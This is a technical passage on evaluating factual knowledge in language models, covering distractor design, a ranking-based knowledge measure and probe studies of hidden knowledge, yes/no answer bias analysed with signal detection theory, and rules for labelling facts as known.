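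Some questions have several right answers, and the reference list may be incomplete. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) says that outdated data and exact matching may explain its models' low scores. For example, "Mission: Impossible" was counted as wrong where the list had "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping relations such as "capital of" and dropping ones such as "has child". *MAPLE* (2026) uses a language model to sort the questions and keeps only those with a single answer. Its instructions distinguish facts that have several values at once (a country's neighbours), facts that change (a company's headquarters) and facts that depend on a system of classification.

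A tester who wants to keep such facts can score them by precision and recall, as *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) does for open questions. Its example is the teams that Lionel Messi has played for. Suppose the reference list contains four teams, and a model accepts three of them and one he never joined. Precision is 0.75 because three of the model's four acceptances are right, and recall is 0.75 because it accepted three of the four correct teams. Validation questions suit these facts well because the model judges each team separately. But the reference list has to be complete, or a supposed distractor may be a team he did play for.

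A question about a fact that changes needs a date. Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty in December 1997, and the new capital, Astana, was officially called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) records the period when each fact was true. It calls a date range correct if it lies entirely inside that period, incorrect if entirely outside, and transitional if partly inside. For Almaty, 1995 is correct, 2005 is incorrect and 1997 is transitional. "Was Almaty the capital of Kazakhstan in 1997?" is a poor validation question because both yes and no are defensible.

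Answers that used to be correct are useful distractors if the tester labels them separately. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, where a model gives an answer that was true when its training data was written, from confabulation, where the answer was never true. A model that accepts Almaty, the former capital of Kazakhstan, as the current one has probably learned something about the country, while a model that accepts Tashkent, the capital of Uzbekistan, has made a different kind of mistake. Calderon and colleagues left out facts that can change.

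### Knowledge as ranking

With a full set of labelled candidates, a tester can ask whether the right ones score higher than the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues turn this into a definition of knowledge. They take all plausible answers to a question, meaning every way of naming an entity of the right type, and form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. For a question q,

K_q = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

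The degree of knowledge, K, is the average of K_q over all paraphrases of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both depend on the scoring method, so the same model can have different values of K for P(True) and for the probability of producing the answer.

Suppose a model gives these scores to five candidates for the capital of France:

| Candidate | Right? | Score |
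|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | 0.98 |
| Lyon | No | 0.75 |
| The city of Paris | Yes | 0.70 |
| Marseille | No | 0.40 |
| London | No | 0.10 |

Two right and three wrong candidates make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. "Paris" ranks above all three wrong answers, while "The city of Paris" ranks above Marseille and London but below Lyon. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so K_q = 5/6, or 0.83. If all six were in the right order under a second wording of the question, K would be (0.83 + 1)/2, or about 0.92, and K* would still be 0.

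Replacing Lyon with "Banana" would probably raise K_q to 1 without any change in the model, so a value of K means little unless the tester reports where the distractors came from. In practice nobody can score every plausible answer, so K is always an estimate based on the candidates the tester included.

K resembles AUROC, except that it compares candidates only within a question. One advantage is that K wouldn't change if a tendency to say yes raised every candidate's log-odds by the same amount. For the same reason, K shows only whether the model scores the right answer above the others, not whether the model would accept that answer.

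A higher K also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues compare two hypothetical models that each rank two right answers and three wrong ones. The first model ranks one right answer first and the other last. The second ranks a wrong answer first, then both right ones, then the other two wrong ones. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the first model orders three correctly and the second orders four, so the second has a higher K even though only the first model's top-ranked answer is right. (The paper gives the scores as 3/10 and 4/10, but there are only six such pairs.)

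### Testing for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues devised this definition to test whether models hold more knowledge than their outputs express. They call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can use the calculations that produce them. They say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

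The researchers tested three post-trained models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These answers are hard to guess, unlike capitals, of which there are only about 200. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by choosing the model's most probable token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. They added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. A language model from a different family then labelled the answers. The definition requires paraphrases of each question, but the researchers used only one wording to keep the experiment manageable.

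They compared three kinds of score:

- The probability of producing the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. They also tried a version that corrects for length, since longer names tend to have lower products.
- P(True), normalised in the same way as the yes-no credence.
- The output of a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each of its layers. Researchers call such a classifier a probe.

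The probe gave the highest K for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3 32B and 200 samples per question, it was 12.5%. P(True) was the best external score in every case.

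For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other right answer had turned up and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases. By the counts in the paper's appendix, the spouse questions had more than 200 different candidates each on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

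For example, one question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma had two right candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Score | Top candidate | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW, 0.761 | 3/8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, both 0.980 | 5/8 |
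| Probe | Volvo Buses, 0.465 | 8/8 |

The probe's ranking is perfect, so by the definition Gemma fully knows the answer, even though the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right and "Volvo" only 0.080. A tester who accepted only candidates scoring above 0.5 would have rejected all six.

Using the models' hidden knowledge to choose answers also improved accuracy only a little. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. The same method would have been right 32.0% of the time if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

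### A trained score against untrained ones

The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled facts and the external scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, each with the right answer and a wrong one. The probe may have learned the test facts during this training. Separately, training might have improved any score, internal or external.

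There is good evidence against the first worry, that the training facts gave away the test facts. The researchers kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers. On a balanced test, these classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the probe was right 64% of the time. If the training facts had given away the answers, the word-based classifiers should have benefited too.

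The second worry remains. Gekhman and colleagues used labelled examples to train the probe to recognise which patterns in the hidden states go with right answers, but they didn't use those examples to improve P(True), for instance by choosing the best of several prompts or by training a small classifier to combine the external scores. They describe their result as a lower bound, since a better internal method might find more knowledge. But a better external method might also find more, which would shrink the gap. Their definition requires the probe to beat every external score, and they tried only a few.

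Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Its log-odds of answering yes were still usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage was only 0.008. Adjusting the threshold between yes and no, using a single number fitted on other problems, raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

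Threshold errors cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. It is more relevant that Villuri and colleagues' probe improved the ranking so little. This shows that an untrained external score can come close to a trained internal one, at least for logic problems whose premises are in the prompt. Recalling an obscure record label is a different task, and Villuri and colleagues leave open whether their result extends beyond artificial problems. They also report a finding that favours the hidden-knowledge reading. Four worked examples in the prompt corrected the small model's threshold but barely improved its ranking (AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.893), so adding a few labelled examples to the P(True) prompt might not have closed the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found.

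A probe may also respond to something other than truth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues found in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) that earlier results on artificial true and false statements carried over poorly to statements generated by models. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training on wrong answers from the model itself. However, they took the wrong answers from outputs sampled at a temperature of 2 and the right ones from the model's most probable outputs, so the two groups may have differed in form as well as truth. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten visible features such as length and completeness predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Short names leave less room for such cues, but the word-based controls don't test for all of them.

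It is also uncertain how much of a probe's information is specific to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another's. Overall, using the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. The advantage was about 5% on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, and there was none in mathematics. These probes read only the question, whereas K compares answers to the same question, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But the same control would be informative here. If a probe on Llama's states ranked Gemma's candidates as well as a probe on Gemma's own, the ranking would reflect what is plausible to language models in general, and the case that Gemma has knowledge it doesn't express would be weaker.

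Other work suggests that some of this knowledge is less hidden than it looks. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the right answer is often among its high-probability tokens. Calderon and colleagues, several of whom worked on the hidden-knowledge study, suggest that a model may be able to recall, in the right context, facts that seem accessible only through its internals. A tester can check this without a probe by applying Calderon and colleagues' passage-completion test to answers that the model never produced when asked.

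## Separating knowledge from a habit of saying yes or no

Even when every candidate is well chosen and correctly labelled, a model's verdict depends both on how well it can tell right candidates from wrong ones and on how readily it says yes to any candidate. A test that uses only right candidates can't separate the two, because a model that always says yes scores 100%.

### Two rates instead of one

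Psychologists call the share of right candidates that a judge accepts the hit rate, H, and the share of wrong candidates it accepts the false-alarm rate, F. A model that always says yes has H = F = 1, and one that flips a coin has H = F = 0.5. Only a difference between the two rates is evidence of knowledge. Balanced accuracy combines them into one number:

balanced accuracy = (H + (1 − F)) / 2.

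Always saying yes, always saying no and flipping a coin all score 0.5.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, depends on the mix of candidates. If a test has three distractors for every right answer, a model that always says no scores 75%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges that plain and balanced accuracy rank differently. The judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 replies, 83 of which contained one. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the other replies, while the other caught 57% and passed 92%. Plain accuracy is higher for the second judge (0.90 against 0.85), but balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's two rates, is higher for the first (0.81 against 0.75).

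The two rates also let a tester correct an estimate of the share of candidates that are right, a method that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a model with H = 0.84 and F = 0.50 says yes to 60% of a new, unlabelled set of candidates. If x is the share that is right, then 0.84x + 0.50(1 − x) = 0.60, so x is about 0.29. This works only if H and F are the same for the new set. When H and F are close together, small errors in either rate produce large errors in x.

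### Sensitivity and the criterion

Balanced accuracy removes much of the effect of answer bias, but not all of it. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, offers a measure called d-prime (d′) that removes the rest if its assumptions hold. Suppose that each candidate gives the model some amount of evidence in its favour. The evidence varies between candidates along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for right candidates is centred d′ above the curve for wrong ones. The model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, the criterion c, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. Then

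H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses these formulas for a memory task in which the judge has to tell old items from new ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which examines when language models decide to act, gives the formulas for working back from the measured rates:

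d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where z is the inverse of Φ. A d′ of zero means that the model can't tell right candidates from wrong ones. A positive criterion means that it leans towards no, and a negative one that it leans towards yes.

Here are three models with the same d′, tested on equal numbers of right and wrong candidates:

| Model | Criterion | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Overall yes-rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
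|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 67% | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 69% | 31% | 50% | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 33% | 0.67 | 1.0 |

All three models separate right from wrong candidates equally well, but other measures can hide this. Model A says yes twice as often as model C, so a tester who looked only at yes-rates would call A gullible and C sceptical. A test with only right candidates would make A look far more knowledgeable than C (84% correct against 50%), and one with only wrong candidates would favour C by the same margin. Balanced accuracy is nearly equal for the three models, but it drops when the bias is strong. At a criterion of 1.5, a model with the same d′ would accept 16% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.57.

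The criterion also determines how far a single verdict can be trusted. When half the candidates are right, a "yes" from model A is correct 63% of the time and a "no" 76% of the time. For model C, the two percentages are swapped.

### Where d-prime misleads

If a model accepts every correct candidate, z(H) is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. The usual correction adds a half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of candidates, but the result then depends on the size of the test. Accepting 100 out of 100 gives a z(H) of 2.58, and accepting 1,000 out of 1,000 gives 3.29. A related problem arose in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where almost every model tested had a hit rate near 1. Since z(H) was practically the same for all of them, differences in d′ reflected only their false-alarm rates.

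The value of d′ also depends on the distractors. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's acceptance rates for the same facts give a d′ of at least 2.4 with the plausible distractors and at least 3.9 with the unrelated ones.

A more technical problem is that the two bell curves may differ in width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured the evidence for an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, and compared correct and incorrect answers from three models. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in every condition. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the estimated spread for incorrect answers was mostly between 0.5 and 0.65 times the spread for correct ones.

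For example, suppose that the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for wrong candidates, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for right ones. With a threshold at 0, the model accepts 84% of right candidates and 50% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1.0. With the threshold at 2, it accepts 50% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones, so d′ is 2.0. The simple formula gives twice the sensitivity even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Cacioli's measurements concern answers that the models produced, not yes-or-no verdicts, so the spreads may be more equal for verdicts. A tester who has only yes-or-no replies at a single threshold can't check whether they are.

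Log-odds avoid the problem, because a tester can compute AUROC from them without choosing a threshold or assuming bell curves. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, converts AUROC to the scale of d′ with the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), and shows that counting verdicts would have hidden a large difference between two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", half of them true, and both answered "False" almost every time. But OLMo 2's log-odds were usually higher for the true statements (d′ = 0.80), while Apertus's were usually higher for the false ones (d′ = −0.88). Moving the threshold would therefore improve OLMo 2's verdicts but couldn't fix those of Apertus.

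### Which way models lean

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun expected language models to do the same, but found that they leaned towards "no" in English. Replacing a choice between two named options with a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In German, the same change increased the number by 220% for Mistral but reduced it by 24% for GPT-4o.

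Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, partly because most of them answered "no" to "Do you disagree…?" more often than they chose the second option when a neutral question named both. This seems to be the wrong comparison. A consistent model that chose the first option, "Valid", should answer "no" when asked whether it disagrees that the clause is valid, so its "no" count should be compared with how often it chose the first option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times, and the gap was larger for the other four models. In English, the models did shift away from the first option under every yes-or-no wording. The order of the options may explain part of this shift, because the neutral question always named that option first and models may favour whatever comes first. The questions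 were also about legal texts in the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about recalled facts.

Other tests have found bias in both directions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They measured bias as accuracy on questions where yes is correct minus accuracy on questions where no is correct, so a model that always says yes scores +1. Fifteen models leaned towards yes and fourteen towards no. Within the Qwen 3 family, the direction changed with size: +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Among stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10.

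Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and tested logic rather than memory. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judging feedback on students' programs accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback, a strong lean towards yes. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that GPT 5.4 at higher reasoning effort and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) also lean towards yes on factual questions. A tester therefore can't assume which way a model will lean, even if its bias on another task is known.

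### More noes where the model knows less

Song and colleagues examined whether the bias depends on what the model knows. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o on seven datasets, three with yes-or-no questions and four with short-answer questions. Before measuring bias, they sorted the questions for each model by whether it had the right answer ("parametric"), a wrong answer ("counter-parametric") or no answer ("absent").

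The model reasoned before answering in both types of dataset. For the short-answer datasets, it answered an open question or replied "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o checked the answer against the reference. For the yes-or-no datasets, it chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", which avoided the words yes and no. Because the order of the options can change the model's choice, and therefore the question's group, the researchers shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions on which the choice stayed the same.

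They then put each question in two formats, as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between two options with the same meanings. For the short-answer datasets, about half the questions contained the right answer and half a wrong answer written by GPT-4o. The measure of bias starts from

Δ = accuracy where no is correct − accuracy where yes is correct,

which is the same as (1 − F) − H. The negative bias score is half the difference between the formats:

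negative bias score = ½ (Δ for yes-or-no − Δ for two options).

Comparing formats is necessary because a high rate of noes isn't always a bias. GPT-4o's wrong answers always differed from the tested model's own answer, so a model whose own answer was wrong should reject both the correct candidate and GPT-4o's. It should do so in either format, so subtracting one format's result from the other's cancels out these rejections.

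The score also has a simple meaning. If every reply counts as a yes or a no, Δ equals 1 minus twice the average of H and F. The negative bias score is therefore the drop in the yes-rate, averaged over the two kinds of question, when the yes-or-no format replaces the two options. Averaging the results over the seven datasets gives these scores:

| Model | Had the right answer | Had a wrong answer | Had no answer |
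|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

When Llama had no answer, its yes-rate was about 58% when choosing between two options and 18% when answering yes or no. In the no-answer group, the score was positive in 24 of 28 cases across all models and datasets. Song and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, in which a model says no when it lacks the knowledge to decide. Mistral is the exception, and model size doesn't explain the differences.

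The negative bias score can mislead because it treats the two-option format as neutral. On one dataset, HotpotQA, Llama said yes to 49% of the yes-or-no questions in the right-answer group, an almost perfect balance, but chose the equivalent of yes 73% of the time when given two options. The score is 0.23, even though the bias was in the two-option format. A tester should look at Δ for each format as well as the difference between them.

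Song and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt. In the no-answer group, the scores were:

| Model | Plain question | With a relevant passage | "Unanswerable" allowed | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Providing a passage with the relevant facts greatly reduced the bias in the three models that showed it. This supports the idea that missing knowledge causes the bias, but a tester can't use the method to measure parametric knowledge, because the passage supplies the answer. Allowing "Unanswerable" as a response reduced the bias about as much.

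Reasoning before answering raised the score for three of the four models, and Song and colleagues conclude that it tends to amplify the bias. This is misleading for Qwen, whose lean towards "no" in the yes-or-no format weakened slightly (Δ fell from 0.83 to 0.79). Its score rose only because its lean in the two-option format disappeared. GPT-4o and Mistral did answer "no" to yes-or-no questions more often after reasoning.

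### What a no can mean

A "no" may mean that the candidate is false or that the model can't tell. Song and colleagues give an example of the second case. They asked GPT-4o whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, which he did. Without reasoning, GPT-4o said yes. When it reasoned first, it correctly named the author as Matt Cohen but wrote that there was no widely available information that he had attended, and answered no.

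The "Unanswerable" option gives some idea of how common this is. In the no-answer group, Qwen replaced about 94% of its noes with "Unanswerable" once it could, and Llama replaced about 78%. The share was 55–62% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Mistral. All four models were less likely to withdraw a yes than a no. Most of the noes from Qwen, Llama and GPT-4o were evidently not firm judgements that the candidate was wrong.

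But the option also removes rejections that were firm enough to be useful. On questions where Qwen had the right answer, it withdrew 60% of its correct rejections, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models choose "none of the above" too rarely doesn't extend to every model and every way of declining to answer.

A tester should therefore be cautious about counting the rejection of a distractor as knowledge. The evidence is much stronger if the model also accepts the right candidate, because a habit of saying no can't explain both replies.

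### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to show the model equal numbers of right and wrong candidates. Plain accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and a model that always gives the same reply scores 50%. This corrects the score, but the model's individual verdicts are still biased. If the prompt includes worked examples, the tester should balance those too. Zhao and colleagues (2021, cited by Hasan and colleagues) found that models tend to give the answer that is most common among the examples, and the one that comes last.

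Telling the model that half the candidates are right would probably shift its bias, but by an unpredictable amount. In Laubrock's main experiment, models judged whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and the prompt stated what share were by an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and changed d′ by only 0.14, so it acted mainly on the bias. A judge who treated the stated share as a prior probability would shift every log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The average shift was 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models.

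**Asking the negated question too** exposes a model that gives the same reply to everything. If it says yes both to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and to "Is it false that Paris is the capital of France?", at least one reply is wrong. With log-odds, a tester can also cancel the bias. Suppose that the model's evidence contributes s to the log-odds of yes for the original question and −s for the negated one, and that a habit of saying yes adds b to both. Half the difference between them is

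½ [(s + b) − (−s + b)] = s.

This works only if the model handles negation correctly. If it ignores the negation, both log-odds are s + b and the difference is zero, so a fact the model knows will look like one it doesn't. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models judged simple statements about cities almost perfectly and did badly only when the statements contained "not". Supervised training on example dialogues fixed this mostly in OLMo 2 and completely in Apertus, so the method is safer with post-trained models.

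The wording of the negation also matters. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 34% with the "not" versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, and its yes-rate rose from 24% to 85%. They note that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, in which case yes is a reasonable reply. "Is it false that…?" had the highest accuracy of the negated forms, at 58%, but the same question with "true" reached 71%.

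A tester can also replace yes and no with **labelled options in shuffled order**. The options can be full statements, as in Song and colleagues' two-option format, or just "(A) Yes (B) No", which is easier to write and usually reduced the lean towards no in every model except Mistral. Shuffling matters because the order can determine the answer. On one set of texts, Laubrock found that the OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" 89% of the time with one order and never with the other. Shuffling cancels out such effects over many questions, but to judge a single fact, the tester still has to ask in both orders. Neither shuffling nor asking in both orders removes a preference for the content of one option, such as Llama's on HotpotQA.

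The last remedy is to **subtract the score of an empty candidate**. The tester asks the same question with a placeholder instead of an answer, such as "Is N/A the capital of France?", and treats the log-odds of yes as the model's bias. Suppose the log-odds are 3.0 for Paris, 0.8 for Lyon and 1.2 for "N/A". Subtracting 1.2 leaves 1.8 for Paris and −0.4 for Lyon, so only Paris still counts as a yes. According to Hasan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues introduced this kind of correction for classification tasks and reported large gains in accuracy. Later versions estimated the bias from words typical of the task (Fei and colleagues, 2023) or from the model's average prediction over a batch of questions (Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

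A model asked to validate an empty candidate, such as "N/A" for the capital of France, may reject it because it is wrong. Subtracting the empty candidate's very low log-odds would then push every real candidate towards yes. Averaging over a batch avoids this, but only if the tester knows roughly what share of the batch is right. If most of the candidates are wrong, the average will be low even for an unbiased model, and the correction will make it accept too many. Both methods need token probabilities, or enough repeated samples to estimate them, and neither changes the order of the candidates for a given question.

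Using a single correction also assumes that the bias is the same for all questions, but Song and colleagues' results contradict this. Llama's Δ on yes-or-no questions was 0.10 where it had the right answer and 0.64 where it had none. A correction fitted to familiar facts would probably leave much of the bias towards "no" on obscure ones, where the tester most needs to know what a "no" means.

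## Sorting facts into known and unknown

Some studies need a label for each fact rather than an average over a test. A developer may want to leave facts that the model lacks out of its training data. A researcher who studies whether a false document can change a model's answer has to know that the model had the right one to begin with. A tester can derive four labels from the model's verdicts on the right candidate and a few distractors:

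| Right candidate | Distractors accepted | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | None | Known |
| Rejected | One | Misbelieved |
| Accepted | One or more | Mixed |
| Rejected | Two or more | Mixed |
| Rejected | None | Unknown |

If the model accepts Paris and rejects Lyon, Marseille and Nice, France's capital counts as known. If it accepts only Lyon, the fact counts as misbelieved. Song and colleagues' three categories (right answer, wrong answer and no answer) don't cover mixed facts, where the model accepts answers that can't all be right.

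"Unknown" means only that the model rejected every candidate it was given, so a tester looking for false beliefs should include the model's own wrong answers among the distractors.

Before applying the table, the tester has to decide what score counts as a yes, how many distractors and paraphrases to use, and whether all or only most of the verdicts must agree. Each choice reduces one kind of error but increases another.

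### How many labels are wrong

Suppose a model has learned 600 of 1,000 facts. It accepts the right candidate for 95% of these, and for 40% of the other 400, where it is guessing. A tester who asks only about the right candidate would label 570 + 160 = 730 facts as known, and 22% of those labels would be wrong.

Now the tester adds three distractors. The model rejects each one 95% of the time where it has the fact and 60% of the time where it doesn't. If all the verdicts are independent, the number of facts labelled known is

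600 × 0.95 × 0.95³ + 400 × 0.40 × 0.60³ ≈ 488.7 + 34.6 ≈ 523.

Only 7% of these labels are wrong, but the rule now misses 111 facts that the model has. Adding distractors always works in both directions:

| Distractors | Facts labelled known | Share of these that are wrong | Facts the model has but the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 | 22% | 30 |
| 1 | 638 | 15% | 59 |
| 3 | 523 | 7% | 111 |
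| 5 | 453 | 3% | 159 |

The other labels are less reliable. With three distractors, the 1,000 facts divide as follows (the columns are slightly off because of rounding):

| Label | Facts the model has | Facts it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 489 | 35 |
| Misbelieved | 4 | 104 |
| Mixed | 82 | 210 |
| Unknown | 26 | 52 |

Only 52 of the 400 facts that the model lacks are classified as unknown. Another 104 look like misbeliefs, although the model in this example has none and is only guessing. Repeating the questions in a second wording would remove most of these, because a guessing model rarely picks the same distractor twice. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, about 9 of the 104 would remain.

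The errors also depend on how much the model knows. If it knew only 200 of the 1,000 facts, as it might for obscure people, 63% of the "known" labels from the single question would be wrong. With three distractors, 30% would still be wrong. A rule that works on capitals may therefore fail on record labels, even if the model's acceptance rates are the same for both.

A tester with graded scores could instead call a fact known whenever the right candidate scores highest. This avoids choosing a threshold, but with three distractors, a model that guesses would pass a quarter of the time. At that rate, 100 of 400 facts would be wrongly labeled known, compared with 35 under the threshold rule.

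### Verdicts that go wrong together

The calculation assumes that verdicts are independent, but verdicts about the same fact can share causes. If a model accepts every candidate on a certain subject, it accepts the distractors along with the right answer. The fact then counts as mixed, so the rule produces fewer false "known" labels than the calculation predicts.

Easy distractors have the opposite effect. If the model either rejects all three or accepts all three, the second and third add nothing, and 15% of the "known" labels are wrong, as with one distractor. The error rate is higher still if the model's guesses favour the right answer. Asked where someone with an Italian name was born, a model might accept Rome and reject Oslo, Nairobi and Kyoto without knowing anything about the person. If all 160 lucky acceptances were of this kind, they would all be labelled "known", and a quarter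 of the "known" labels would be wrong. Using Milan, Naples and Turin as distractors would help.

The true error rate in this example could therefore be anywhere from zero to 25%, and a tester can't tell where in that range it falls from the acceptance rates alone. The tester can check the rule by applying it to invented people and places, where any "known" label is a mistake. However, a model may reject unfamiliar names outright, which would make the rule look better than it is.

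### Whether all the answers must agree

Requiring agreement across paraphrases raises the same trade-off. If the tester asks about the right candidate in five wordings, and the verdicts are independent with the acceptance rates above, requiring five yeses keeps 77% of the facts the model has and 1% of those it lacks. Requiring at least four keeps 98% of the facts it has and 9% of those it lacks, which looks like the better rule for most purposes. However, a model that favours an answer for a bad reason may do so in every wording, so the real gain from using several wordings is smaller than these figures suggest.

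Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured the effects of such choices, though with open-ended questions. They wanted to filter a model's fine-tuning data to remove claims the model doesn't know. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case about 3,500 conversations. For each claim in the data that required knowledge, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, and the base model Qwen 3 4B answered each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

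By default, a claim was known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. The researchers also tried other rules, fine-tuned a model on the claims that each one kept, and checked what the resulting models wrote about assorted topics and in short biographies:

| Questions that must support the claim | Questions that may contradict it | Claims labelled known | Correct claims, assorted topics | Correct claims, biographies |
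|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83% | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| 2 | Any number | 85% | 80.5% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 79% | 82.8% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 62% | 84.3% | 49.3% |
| 3, with both answers | 2 | 54% | 82.3% | 49.8% |

With the same model and the same answers, the share of claims labelled known ranges from 54% to 85% depending on the rule, so a report that a model "knows" some percentage of facts means little unless it states the rule. The two strictest rules produced clearly more accurate biographies, but the resulting models also gave less information. On the assorted topics, the number of correct claims fell from 6,877 under the most lenient rule to 5,206 under the strictest.

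Becker and colleagues tolerate some contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers, and one of them may appear to contradict the claim. They require more than one supporting question because a question too close to the claim can reveal the answer. A validation question asks about one candidate at a time, which avoids the problem of several right answers. But it always reveals the answer, so verdicts need distractors as well as paraphrases.

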